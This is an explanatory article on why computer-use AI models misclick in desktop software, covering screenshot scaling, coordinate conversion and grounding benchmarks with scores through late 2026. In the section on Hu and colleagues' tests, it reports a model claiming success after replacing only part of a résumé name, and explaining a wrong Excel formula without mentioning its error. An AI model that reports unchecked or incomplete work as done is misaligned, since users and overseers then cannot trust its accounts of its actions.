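# Mouse-click errors of multimodal AI models in desktop software

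## How a model turns a screenshot into a mouse click

Since late 2024, AI companies have offered models that operate a computer roughly as a person does, by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. These models are multimodal, meaning that they take in images as well as text. A user types a task in ordinary words, and the model works towards it through the graphical user interface, or GUI (the windows, buttons, menus and icons on the screen). Much commercial software gives outside programs no other way to operate it, which is a large part of these models' appeal.

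To click the mouse, the model outputs a pair of coordinates (x, y), called a click point, and ordinary software presses the mouse button there. If the pair is wrong, the click lands on empty background or on some other control, and the application responds as it would to a person's click. *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic's account of its first release of such a model in October 2024, describes an accidental click made while staff were filming demonstrations. The model, Claude, stopped a long screen recording, and the staff lost all the footage.

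### The loop between model and computer

The model has no direct connection to the computer. A program called a harness takes screenshots, sends them to the model and carries out its clicks. Developers who use the model supply both the harness and the computer, as Willison (2024) explained in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*. Anthropic's demonstration code clicked by calling xdotool, a Linux utility that imitates a mouse.

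Suppose a user writes "save the document and close it". The word processor is showing a dialog with three buttons (Save, Don't Save and Cancel) on a screen 1280 pixels wide and 720 high. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the reference documentation for developers as of October 2026, the exchange runs like this:

1. The harness sends the model the instruction and declares which actions it can perform. Anthropic's current set has 17, among them `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `key`.
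2. The model replies with a request for a screenshot. The harness captures the screen and returns the image.
3. The model replies with an action and its coordinates: `left_click` at [640, 414].
4. The harness moves the pointer to that point, presses the button and sends back a short text such as "OK".
5. The model requests another screenshot and compares it with what it expected. If the dialog has closed, it goes on to the next step. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting an action, or when the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

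The "OK" in step 4 means only that the harness performed the click, so a click four pixels below the Save button returns the same "OK" as a click in the middle of it. The model can detect a miss only if it takes another screenshot and reads it correctly. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes the outcome of an action without checking, and suggests a prompt telling it to take a screenshot and judge the result after every step.

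Current models can also bundle several actions into one reply, such as a click on a search box, some typing and then a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails. A click in the wrong place doesn't count as a failure, so the harness still types the text into whatever control has keyboard focus. Because the model sees only a series of still images, it misses any notification that appears and disappears between two screenshots.

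### Pixels and the 0 to 1000 grid

The pair [640, 414] means 640 pixels to the right (x) and 414 pixels down (y) from the top left corner of the screenshot. These are pixels of the image the model received, which may be smaller than the real screen because models accept images only up to a certain size.

To say whether a click was right, one needs the target box, the rectangle around the correct element. Let the Save button run from x = 600 to x = 680 and from y = 400 to y = 428. A click point is a hit if

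600 ≤ x ≤ 680 and 400 ≤ y ≤ 428.

The point (640, 414) is the exact centre. It has 40 pixels to spare on either side but only 14 above and below. Most buttons and menu rows are also wider than they are tall, so a smaller error is enough to miss them vertically than horizontally. Anthropic instructed its first computer-use model to put the tip of the cursor in the centre of the element and to stay off the edges, according to the instructions Willison reprinted.

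Other models use normalised coordinates, which express a position as a fraction of the image's width W and height H, multiplied by 1000 and rounded:

x′ = 1000 · x / W  y′ = 1000 · y / H

On the 1280 by 720 screenshot, the centre of the Save button becomes (500, 575), and these coordinates stay the same if the image is resized. The harness has to convert them back to pixels before it clicks, which gives 500 / 1000 × 1280 = 640 and 575 / 1000 × 720 = 414. Rounding loses a little precision, since one step of the grid covers 1.28 pixels horizontally on this screen and 3.84 pixels on a screen 3840 pixels wide. This hardly matters for a Save button, but it starts to matter for a target only a few pixels across.

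Google trained its Gemini models to use this grid and to return whole boxes. In *Building a tool showing how Gemini Pro can return bounding boxes*, Willison (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for a box around every goat in a photograph. One answer was [200, 90, 745, 527], in the order top, left, bottom, right. In an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, that box would stretch from about x = 115 to x = 675 and from y = 144 to y = 536, and a harness could click its middle. The vertical coordinate comes first, the reverse of Anthropic's order.

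A harness that mixes up these conventions causes misses that look like the model's errors in locating the target. If it treats the normalised pair (500, 575) as pixels, the click falls 140 pixels to the left of the Save button's centre and 161 pixels below it, although the model located the button exactly. Willison had a similar problem when some of Gemini's boxes appeared in the wrong place on his photographs. The cause was a tag in his phone's image files that marks a photograph as rotated, although unreliable output from the model had seemed the likely reason. Gemini's programming interface apparently ignored the tag, so some boxes came back rotated by 180 degrees.

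### Deciding what to click, and finding it

Clicking Save requires planning and visual grounding. Planning is choosing what to do next, here answering the dialog before doing anything else and choosing Save rather than Cancel. Visual grounding is finding the place on the screen that an instruction or intention refers to, here the rectangle labeled "Save".

Suppose the click lands at (740, 414), in the middle of Don't Save, and the user's work is lost. The model may have taken "close it" as the important half of the request and decided to discard the changes, which is a planning error with correct grounding. Or it may have correctly chosen Save but placed the button 100 pixels too far to the right, which is a grounding error. The harness logs the same line in both cases, `left_click` at [740, 414]. A clearer instruction may fix the planning error but won't fix the grounding error, which a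 sharper image may fix instead.

Other evidence can sometimes separate planning errors from grounding errors. Models often write a sentence before they act, and if a model writes "I'll click Save" but gives the coordinates of Don't Save, that suggests a grounding error. For this purpose, Anthropic recommends reading a summary of the model's reasoning, which developers have to switch on because recent Claude models omit it by default. Such text is only a clue, since a model's account of its reasons may be incomplete. A cleaner method removes planning by showing the model one fixed screenshot, naming the element ("click the Save button") and checking whether the click point falls in the target box. Most benchmarks of click accuracy work this way. Some developers build the separation into the system, with one model that chooses the action and another that locates the target.

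### How models learned to point

Models could describe a screen before they could locate anything on it. OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024) could list the buttons in a screenshot and explain what they did, but could not reliably say where they were. Willison remarked in August 2024, when he tried Gemini's bounding boxes, that GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 could not yet produce them. Two months later he called coordinates the most important new feature of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024 together with computer use.

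Anthropic explained that Claude looks at the screenshot and counts how many pixels the cursor must move, vertically or horizontally, and that training it to count accurately was critical. The company compared the difficulty to that of counting the letters in a word, which language models also did badly. "Counting" describes the skill that Anthropic trained, not necessarily what happens inside the network. Anthropic trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and the developers were surprised at how quickly the ability carried over to other software. On OSWorld, a benchmark of whole computer tasks, Claude scored 14.9%, about double the next-best model but far below the 70 to 75% typical of people. Anthropic called its computer use "slow and often error-prone".

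Within weeks, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn of GUI Agent*, tested the model on 20 tasks in 12 programs and websites, on Windows and macOS. A person watched each run and judged the final state. The model completed 16 tasks and failed 4, three of them in Microsoft Office. The researchers sorted errors into planning errors; action errors, in which the model carries out a sound plan badly; and critic errors, in which it misjudges the result of its own work.

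The failure on the Fox Sports website was entirely a planning error. The model had to find Formula 1 in a list of sports. It clicked accurately on "MORE" but did not see Formula 1 in the visible part of the list. It should have scrolled down, but it went to the "ACCOUNT" tab and reached a login screen.

In one Excel task, the model correctly identified the "ACTUAL" column as the one to add up but dragged the mouse over cells C6 to C15 instead of D6 to D16, one column to the left and one row short. Hu and colleagues class this as an action error. It looks like a positioning error on a dense grid of identical cells, although they also mention weak mathematical reasoning. The model then explained its formula without mentioning the mistake.

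A PowerPoint task is harder to classify. The user wanted numbered items, but the model clicked a toolbar button that applied bullets. It may have confused two similar small icons, which would be a grounding error, or it may have chosen the wrong command. It noticed the bullets in the next screenshot and tried to correct them, but its drag didn't select all the text, it had trouble locating the numbering button, and it didn't properly check whether numbers had replaced the bullets. Hu and colleagues classify the case as a critic error, which fits the last step but not the initial wrong click.

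A click can fail even when the plan and position are correct, as in the fourth failure. The model was asked to replace the name "Janna Gardner" on a résumé. It double-clicked the name, which in Word selects a single word, so it replaced only "Gardner" and then reported success.

The model's success on sixteen of twenty tasks is weak evidence of how accurately it clicks. The researchers chose the tasks themselves, and the game tasks came with detailed instructions, in one case including the position of an icon. More importantly, the model can misclick and still complete a task. In one of the sixteen successes, it right-clicked to open the formatting options for a slide's background but hit the title box, which brought up a menu without the option it needed. It detected the mistake and finished the task through the Design tab. Task success rates don't count such errors, and tests that score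 clicks on fixed screenshots don't measure whether the model can recover from them.

### The models of late 2026

GPT-4o, the baseline in much of the early research, is now an old model. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and will shut off the last versions for developers on 14 January 2027. OpenAI shut off its first dedicated computer-use model on 23 July 2026, according to its *Deprecations*. Error rates for these models, or for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, don't describe current systems.

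The leading public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November and listed vision among its improvements in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

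Models of this generation hit most ordinary targets, such as a Save button in a dialog. But Anthropic still warns developers that Claude may make mistakes when it outputs coordinates, and it publishes a troubleshooting table for clicks that miss. The open question is which clicks still go wrong, and whether the cause is the image the harness sent, the size or look of the target, or the model's choice of what to click.

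## Sizing the screenshot and mapping the coordinates back

A harness can cause a click error before the model even sees the screenshot. Many screens are larger than the images a model accepts, so the harness can either shrink the screenshot itself or send the full image and let the model's programming interface (API) shrink or reject it. Shrinking removes detail, and a small checkbox may end up blurred and only a few pixels wide. It also changes the scale of the coordinates. The model names a point in the small image, and the harness has to convert that point to screen coordinates before it clicks. If the conversion is wrong, the click misses even if the model pointed at the exact centre of the right control.

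### How large an image each model accepts

Claude models read an image in visual tokens, each made from a patch of 28 by 28 pixels. An image of width W and height H therefore costs

⌈W / 28⌉ × ⌈H / 28⌉ visual tokens,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Anthropic's *Vision*, the company's guide to image input, sets one limit on the longer side and another on the number of tokens. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models accept 2576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 visual tokens, about 3.75 megapixels. Earlier models accept 1568 pixels and 1,568 tokens. Anthropic has also stated the older limit as 1.15 megapixels, which is a little stricter, because 1,568 patches cover about 1.23 megapixels.

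To fit 1.15 megapixels, a screenshot of a 4K monitor (3840 by 2160 pixels) has to be scaled by a factor of √(1,150,000 / 8,294,400), or 0.372. It becomes about 1430 by 804, and a checkbox 16 pixels across shrinks to about 6 pixels. (The token rule allows slightly more, 1456 by 819, but the checkbox is still about 6 pixels.) On Opus 4.7 and later models, the same screenshot becomes 2576 by 1449, and the checkbox about 11 pixels. A click point misses the checkbox if it is more than 3 pixels from the centre in the smaller screenshot, or a little over 5 pixels in the larger one.

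The token limit usually takes effect before the edge limit. A screen of 1512 by 982 pixels, the example in Anthropic's scaling code, has both sides under the 1568-pixel edge limit. But it needs 54 × 36 = 1,944 tokens, so an older Claude model receives it scaled down to about 1372 by 891. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide to working with positions in images, identifies overlooking the token limit as the most common cause of misaligned coordinates.

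OpenAI's models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the developer chooses a level of detail for each image. Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-6 Astra, the level "original" keeps the screenshot at full size unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels. The API rejects an image that needs more than 30,000 patches. A 4K screenshot needs 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches, so it stays at full size and the checkbox keeps its 16 pixels. Few real screens come near the patch limit. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives the example of an image 6000 pixels square, which is over the limit because it needs 35,344 patches.

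The level "high" allows only 2,500 patches, and OpenAI advises against both "high" and "low" for computer use. If a harness omits the setting, GPT-5.5 and later models use "original", but GPT-5.4 uses "high", which reduces the 4K screenshot to 2048 by 1152. GPT-4o had no "original" level. Its API fits an image into a square of 2048 pixels and then reduces the shorter side to 768, which shrinks the checkbox to under 6 pixels. This reduction may explain some of GPT-4o's poor clicking in early research.

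| Model and setting | A 3840 × 2160 screenshot becomes | A 16-pixel checkbox becomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "high" | 1365 × 768 | 5.7 pixels |
| Claude models before Opus 4.7 | 1456 × 819 | 6.1 pixels |
| GPT-5.4, "high" | 2048 × 1152 | 8.5 pixels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and later | 2576 × 1449 | 10.7 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3840 × 2160 | 16 pixels |

Google states Gemini's limits in tokens per image rather than pixels, so there is no comparable figure for the checkbox. According to Google's *Media resolution*, Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models use about 1,120 tokens per image by default and 2,240 at the "ultra_high" setting, which Google recommends for computer use. Developers have to request that setting for each image. The sample code in Google's *Computer use* doesn't request it, so unless the computer-use tool changes the default, anyone who copies the code gets half the recommended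 number of tokens per screenshot.

### Converting the click back to the screen

To convert the pixel coordinates that a model returns, the harness computes

x on screen = x returned × (screen width / image width)

and the same for y with the heights. Suppose the screen is 1920 by 1080, the harness sends it at 1280 by 720, and the model returns (640, 360). Both ratios are 1.5, so the click belongs at (960, 540), the middle of the screen. A harness that skips this step clicks at (640, 360) on the real screen, 320 pixels too far left and 180 pixels too high.

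The error always points towards the top left corner and grows with the target's distance from that corner. A click meant for (1900, 1060), near the clock in the taskbar, lands 633 pixels too far left and 353 too high. A click meant for a File menu centred at (45, 15) lands at (30, 10), which is probably still on the word "File". A developer who tests a new harness by opening the File menu would therefore see nothing wrong. Clicking something near the bottom right is a better test.

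Anthropic recommends drawing the model's click points onto the source screenshots when clicks go wrong. The drawing helps distinguish a conversion error from a grounding error. If the returned point is on the button in the image the harness sent, but the real click missed, the error is in the conversion.

Gemini models give click positions on a grid of 0 to 1000 (0 to 999 in Google's current list of actions), so the harness doesn't need to know how far Google's servers shrank the image, and developers don't declare a display size. The click can still land in the wrong place if the harness converts the grid position with the wrong dimensions, such as those of the whole monitor when the screenshot shows only a browser window.

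If the API does the shrinking, the harness has to work out what size the model saw. Anthropic publishes code for this, and shortcuts fail in several ways:

- **Scaling to the edge limit alone.** On the older Claude models, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot becomes 1456 by 819. Someone who knows only the limit of 1568 pixels would expect 1568 by 882. Every converted coordinate then comes out 7% too small, and a click meant for (1600, 900) lands at about (1486, 836).
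- **Counting the padding.** Claude's API fills the right and bottom edges with blank pixels until each side is a multiple of 28, so 1456 by 819 becomes 1456 by 840. If the harness divides by 840 instead of 819, x is correct but y is 2.5% too small. A target at y = 1000 receives its click at y = 975, which is enough to hit the menu row above.
- **Using the limits of another model.** Suppose a developer moves from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and leaves the old limits in the code. The newer model sees a 4K screenshot at 2576 by 1449 and puts the centre of the screen at (1288, 724). The harness still assumes 1456 by 819, multiplies by 2.64 and clicks at about (3397, 1909), near the bottom right corner.

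None of these mistakes produces an error message. Anthropic prefers that developers shrink the screenshot before sending it, to a size that the API won't change, so that the harness knows the image's final dimensions. Developers can also mark an image so that the API rejects it if it is too large instead of shrinking it, and the error gives the largest size that would fit. By default, the API still shrinks oversized images without notice.

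Apple's Retina displays add a further factor of two. The operating system places controls using logical coordinates, say 1512 by 982, but a screenshot is twice that size in each direction, 3024 by 1964. If the harness clicks in logical coordinates but takes positions from the screenshot without halving them, the click lands at twice the correct distance from the top left corner, so the error is now down and to the right. Clicks meant for anything in the right or lower half of the display land off the screen.

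The harness can correct for this in two ways. It can shrink the screenshot to 1512 by 982, after which the model's coordinates need no conversion, provided the model accepts that size. Or it can send a larger image and divide the model's coordinates by the combined factor. A recent Claude model would accept about 2380 by 1546, which shows each control more than 50% wider and taller than the first method does. The larger image uses more tokens, and the extra conversion is another possible source of error.

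### What Anthropic changed in August 2026

Under Anthropic's earlier computer-use tool, the harness declared the display's width and height, and Claude returned coordinates in that declared space. The API shrank any screenshot over its size limits. If a harness declared 1920 by 1080 and sent an image of that size, Claude Opus 4.6 saw a smaller image but still had to return coordinates on the 1920 by 1080 scale. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026), published on 13 May, calls this mismatch the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. It ranks shrinking the screenshot before sending it above almost any other improvement. Anthropic based this on internal experiments and reports significant accuracy losses when images exceed the limits, but gives no figures.

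The August 2026 toolset removed the declaration of display width and height. Anthropic's reference documentation states that coordinates always refer to the pixels of the screenshot the harness returned, and that the API rejects requests that still contain a display width or height. The API also rejects oversized screenshots instead of shrinking them. The same rule applies to the enlarged views that the model can request with the zoom action.

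After the change, two faults that used to be silent cause a visible error, because a harness that sends too large an image stops on its first screenshot. The harness still has to convert the coordinates back to the screen. The API doesn't receive the real screen's size, so it can't detect when a harness sends a 1280 by 720 image and fails to multiply the coordinates by 1.5.

The old rules still apply in some cases. On Anthropic's own API, Claude 5.5 and later models accept only the new toolset, while Opus 4.7 and the 4.6 models accept only the earlier tool. Amazon Bedrock still uses the earlier tool for all Claude models. A developer who switches between models may have to support both.

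Code written for the old rules can also fail under the new ones. In May, Anthropic published a function that computes the largest allowed screenshot from the long edge and a total of 3.75 megapixels. It works for a 16:9 4K screen, where it gives 2576 by 1449, exactly the limit of 4,784 tokens. For a 2560 by 1600 laptop screen, it gives 2449 by 1530, which takes 88 × 55 = 4,840 tokens, 56 too many. The old API would have shrunk the image slightly further without notice, but the new toolset rejects it. Sizing by tokens, as Anthropic now advises, gives about 2420 by 1512.

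The code sample in the August documentation has the opposite problem, because it uses the limits of the older models. Anthropic points this out in a note beside the sample, but a developer who copies the code unchanged will shrink a 4K screenshot to about 1430 by 804 for a model that accepts 2576 by 1449. The code still runs without an error, but the checkbox in the screenshot is 6 pixels wide instead of 11.

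Once a request contains more than 20 images, a stricter size limit applies to every image in it. In a long task, a harness that resends earlier screenshots reaches that count within a few dozen rounds. Anthropic's computer-use documentation gives the limit as 2000 pixels per side, while its image guide gives 3000. The difference matters for a 4K screen, because a screenshot 2576 pixels wide would exceed the first limit but not the second, and the request could fail in the middle of a task.

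A harness could avoid the stricter limit by deleting old screenshots, but on models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, deleting one invalidates the reasoning the model produced after it. Anthropic therefore advises keeping both sides of each screenshot at 2000 pixels or less. At that size, the 4K checkbox shrinks to about 8 pixels.

### Which resolution to start from

In its May advice, Anthropic recommended 1280 by 720 as the starting point for the Claude 4.6 family. That size uses about 80% of the pixel budget, is common in training data, and suits both modern websites and older desktop programs. For Opus 4.7, the company recommended 1920 by 1080 and reported a meaningful gain in quality over 1280 by 720. It said 2560 by 1440 was within that model's budget, but advised against sending any model 4K screenshots without downscaling them. It also warned against anything below 960 by 540,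 because small controls lose too much detail.

The August documentation covers newer models with the same high limits, but its advice is closer to what suited the older ones. It recommends 1024 by 768 or 1280 by 720 for desktop tasks and 1280 by 800 or 1366 by 768 for web applications. It warns against exceeding 1920 by 1080 "to prevent performance issues" and doesn't mention the gain Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.7 at 1920 by 1080. For a recent model, the starting resolutions in the two documents differ by more than a factor of two in pixel count.

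Part of the disagreement comes from confusing display size with screenshot size. The August list is for choosing a display resolution, and many harnesses run the software on a virtual display that they can set to any size. On a virtual display of 1280 by 720, the 16-pixel checkbox is still 16 pixels wide in the screenshot. If the harness instead shrinks a screenshot of a 4K desktop to 1280 by 720, the checkbox is about 5 pixels wide. Both images have the same dimensions, but targets in the second are much harder to click. A small display shows less at once, however, so the model has to scroll more.

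Where the harness can't change the display, as on a user's own computer, it is better to follow the May advice to increase the display scaling, which makes the operating system draw everything larger, or to send only the relevant part of the screen. The choice of model also matters. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 4.6 more robust to heavy shrinking than the otherwise stronger Opus 4.6, and found that Opus 4.7 largely closed the gap.

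OpenAI, by contrast, recommends sending the screenshot at full size, which it says improves click accuracy, and shrinking it only when the image costs too much or exceeds the limit. For shrunken screenshots, it reports strong results at 1440 by 900 and 1600 by 900. Google uses 1440 by 900 in its Gemini examples but doesn't present it as the best choice. None of the three companies has published the measurements behind these recommendations, so a developer with an unusual application has to test a few sizes on its screens.

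Higher resolution also makes screenshots more expensive and slower to process, because the model reads every patch. A 1280 by 720 screenshot takes 1,196 tokens on Claude, one of 1920 by 1080 takes 2,691, and one at the high limit takes 4,784. At Claude Opus 5.5's full price of $4 per million input tokens, the largest costs about 2 cents each time the model reads it. On GPT-6 Astra, a 4K screenshot at "original" detail takes roughly 9,800 tokens, compared with about 1,600 for one of 1440 by 900.

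The harness should keep the screen's proportions at any screenshot size. If it squeezes a 1920 by 1080 screen into 1024 by 768, widths shrink to 53% and heights to 71%. The square checkbox becomes a rectangle of about 9 by 11 pixels, and text looks condensed. The conversion then needs separate factors for x and y, and a harness that uses the horizontal factor for both puts a click meant for the middle of the screen 180 pixels too low. Forcing a 16:10 laptop screen into 1280 by 720 causes milder distortion. Anthropic found that computing the best size for each screen was only modestly more accurate than a fixed 1280 by 720, so proportions matter less than staying within the limits.

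Anthropic also compared several common methods of resizing an image and found identical results. It suggests compressing large screenshots to speed up requests, but warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text hard to read, especially when software compresses the same image more than once.

### Putting the instruction before the image

Anthropic advises developers to put the text ("Click on the Submit button") before the screenshot. It states that this order improves click accuracy, because the model then processes the image with the target already specified, but it doesn't say by how much. Google's *Image understanding* gives the same advice for any request that combines one image with text.

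In May, Anthropic's documentation listed the wrong order of content in a message as a likely cause of clicks that are consistently offset in one direction. That is hard to explain, since the order doesn't change the scale of the coordinates. The August documentation no longer lists this cause.

In a running task, the order of text and images is mostly fixed, because the user's instruction opens the conversation and the screenshots arrive later as results of the model's requests. The advice matters more when a program sends a single screenshot with a single instruction, as most tests of click accuracy do. If two such tests order the text and image differently, part of the difference between their scores may come from the order rather than the models.

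## Measuring click accuracy on fixed screenshots

Most tests of click accuracy use the method described in the first section, with one fixed screenshot, one instruction and one click point per item. The click isn't carried out on a real computer. A short program checks whether the point is inside the target box and moves on to the next item, so the model gets no second screenshot that could show it had missed.

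### Point-in-box accuracy

The usual score is point-in-box accuracy, the share of click points that fall inside the target box. An item scores 1 if the click point lies within the edges of the box and 0 otherwise. Over N items,

accuracy = number of hits / N.

Some models return a box instead of a point. Li, Meng and colleagues, in *ScreenSpot-Pro*, count the centre of that box as the click.

The rule is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it ignores how far a click misses and how much harm it would do. The Save button from the first section runs from x = 600 to 680 and from y = 400 to 428. A click at (640, 432) misses it by four pixels and a click at (20, 20) misses it by hundreds, but both score 0. A click on Don't Save, which would lose the user's document, also scores the same as a harmless click on empty background.

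*GUI-Primitives* (2026), a diagnostic test of grounding, adds a looser score that accepts any click within twice the target's diagonal. The Save button's diagonal is about 85 pixels, so the limit is about 170 pixels. A click on the centre of Don't Save, 100 pixels from the centre of Save, would therefore count as correct. The looser score helps to distinguish small misses from gross errors when used with the strict score, but on its own it would overrate a model that clicks the wrong button.

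Point-in-box accuracy can also be measured only when the target is visible in the screenshot. In real use, a model may look for a button that an open dialog covers or that a newer version of the program no longer has, and it should then report that the button isn't visible. A test where every instruction has a visible target doesn't penalize a model that would name a point even without one.

The score also depends on how the annotator drew the box. Li and colleagues told annotators to box a menu item's whole clickable area, not only its text. If the annotators had boxed only the text, a click on the blank part of the row would have counted as a miss, even though the menu would have opened normally.

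### How the main benchmarks are built

ScreenSpot (2024), which later benchmarks followed, uses screenshots from phones, desktop software and websites. ScreenSpot-V2 corrects wrong labels in the original. It has 1,269 tasks, according to *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on models that operate GUIs, and most of its screenshots are smaller than 2560 by 1440 pixels.

Li and colleagues object that many ScreenSpot images are crops of a larger screen, which leaves out most of the places a model could click by mistake. Their example is a 960 by 540 crop with the instruction "Sound settings". They also plotted the accuracy of four models on ScreenSpot-V2 against target size, and all four did worse as the targets got smaller.

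The ScreenSpot-Pro benchmark uses full screens and small targets. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as AutoCAD, Photoshop, MATLAB and Excel, plus ordinary operations in Windows, macOS and Linux. Experts with at least five years' experience of an application recorded the items, where possible during their normal work. A capture tool ran in the background and froze the screen when the expert pressed a shortcut key, so that the expert could immediately draw a box around the target and write the instruction.

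At least two annotators then reviewed each item. They removed ambiguous instructions and made sure that the model could carry out each remaining one on the visible screen, without first opening a menu or switching windows. About 62% of the targets have text, counting icons with a label beside them, and the rest are bare icons.

The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot in ScreenSpot-Pro and 2.01% in ScreenSpot. On a 2560 by 1440 screen, 0.07% is about 2,600 pixels, or a square 51 pixels on a side. The share matters more than the pixel count because it stays the same when the image is shrunk. For a Claude model with a limit of 1,568 visual tokens, the average ScreenSpot-Pro target takes up roughly one token's worth of the image, and the average ScreenSpot target takes up about 30. At the newer limit of 4,784 tokens, the average ScreenSpot-Pro target takes up a little over three.

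OSWorld-G, a companion to the whole-task benchmark OSWorld, has 564 items. *GTA1* (2025), which introduces a family of grounding models, lists five kinds of task in OSWorld-G: text matching, element recognition, layout understanding, precise manipulation and refusal. In the refusal items, no element on the screen fits the instruction, and the model should decline to click. A grounding model that can only output coordinates fails all of these items.

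OSWorld-G also has a second set of instructions that includes the software knowledge needed to follow the first. For example, "Open the settings" might become "click the gear-shaped icon in the top right corner". The difference between a model's scores on the two sets gives some idea of how many misses come from not knowing what an icon means.

MMBench-GUI L2, the grounding level of a larger benchmark that covers Windows, macOS, Linux, Android, iOS and the web, similarly gives each target a basic and an advanced instruction. The basic one describes how the element looks and roughly where it is, and the advanced one describes what it does. UI-Vision covers only desktop software, with 83 applications, and tests more than single clicks. Models must locate a named element in one part, locate a region of the layout in another, and predict the next action in a third.

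Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) built *PointerBench*, the newest of these tests, to test kinds of precision that the older benchmarks leave out. Its 1,500 items fall into three suites of 500. PointerBench-Sheets covers spreadsheets, including column dividers one to three pixels wide. PointerBench-Text covers words, single characters and cursor positions in documents, and PointerBench-Pro covers icons, labels and other controls in 100 professional applications. Every screenshot is 1024 by 768 pixels.

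### ScreenSpot-Pro scores from 2025 to late 2026

ScreenSpot-Pro has the longest record of scores. Li and colleagues tested twelve models in the original paper. OS-Atlas-7B, a small open model trained specifically for GUIs, scored highest at 18.9%. UGround scored 16.5% and AriaUI 11.3%, and no other model reached 10%.

GPT-4o scored 0.8%, or about 13 hits in 1,581 attempts. Random clicking would be expected to produce one. GPT-4o found no bare icons. It did understand the screens, however. When it chose which parts of the screen OS-Atlas should search, a method called ScreenSeekeR, the pair reached 48.1%. The paper's tables include no Claude model, so it gives no baseline for Anthropic's models.

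Scores rose quickly after that. *POINTS-GUI-G* (February 2026), a paper on training grounding models, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 72.7% and its own 8-billion-parameter model at 59.9%. The table breaks down other models' scores by application type but not Gemini's, so the Gemini figure probably comes from Google's own reporting.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one model, gives 87.3% for Mythos 5 and 79.3% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. A system card is the technical document a company publishes with a new model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 92.7% for that model and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GroundAnything* (September 2026), a paper about a fast grounding model, gives 93.17% for GPT-6 Astra, seven or eight items more than OpenAI's figure, and 75.96% for its own model.

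| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro score | Source of the figure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8% | Li and colleagues | No search method |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | Li and colleagues | No search method |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7% | *POINTS-GUI-G* | Not stated |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | OpenAI | No tools, best result at any effort level |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 79.3% | Anthropic | No tools, mean of five runs |
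| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.0% | Anthropic | Python and image cropping, mean of five runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87.3% | Anthropic | No tools, mean of five runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | Anthropic | Python and image cropping, mean of five runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | OpenAI | No tools, best result at any effort level |

At these levels, the number of misses is more informative than the accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 365 of the 1,581 targets, and the newer GPT-6 Astra missed about 115, less than a third as many. In a task that needs twenty clicks, this difference matters far more than the rise in accuracy from 77% to 93% suggests.

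These documents cover none of the three leading models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4). Laboratories report ScreenSpot-Pro scores irregularly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has no section on the benchmark and reports results on whole computer tasks instead. The benchmark's official website, *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard*, lists its last update as 30 September 2025. Anyone can download the 1,581 screenshots with their answers, so a later model may score high because it trained on them.

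Models have little room left to improve on easier tests. *GroundAnything* reports that its own model scores 95.60% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 81.21% on OSWorld-G, behind GPT-6 Astra on both.

Models have more room to improve on PointerBench, a newer benchmark. The best average over its three suites is Claude Fable 5's 83.2%. Claude Opus 5 averages 81.1%, and GPT-5.6 Sol averages 77.7%. All three score above 97% on the spreadsheet suite, but on the text suite, where targets include the gap between two letters, they score 69.6%, 63.2% and 53.4%, respectively.

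### Why two scores may not be comparable

The table mixes several ways of running the same test, which can change how models rank. In Anthropic's four figures, Mythos 5 beats Mythos Preview by 8 points without tools, but Mythos Preview wins by 2.3 points when both models have Python and a cropping tool that lets them look at part of the image again.

Mythos 5's 8-point gain over Mythos Preview without tools reflects both a better model and sharper images. Anthropic shrank every screenshot, together with its target box, to the largest size each model accepts. Mythos Preview had the older Claude limits and Mythos 5 the newer, higher ones, so a 16-pixel icon on a 4K screen was about 6 pixels wide for Mythos Preview and 11 for Mythos 5.

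Cropping restores some of the detail the older model lost, which would explain why the tools raised its score by 13.7 points and Mythos 5's by 3.4. It doesn't explain why the older model then scored higher than Mythos 5, and Anthropic gives no reason.

Small changes to the prompt matter too. Anthropic used to state the image's dimensions in the prompt with the blank padding included. While testing Mythos 5, its staff noticed a few cases in which the model became confused because the size of the image in its file system didn't match the size stated in the prompt. They changed the prompt to give the dimensions without padding and retested the earlier models. Scores for those models in older Anthropic documents therefore come from a different version of the test.

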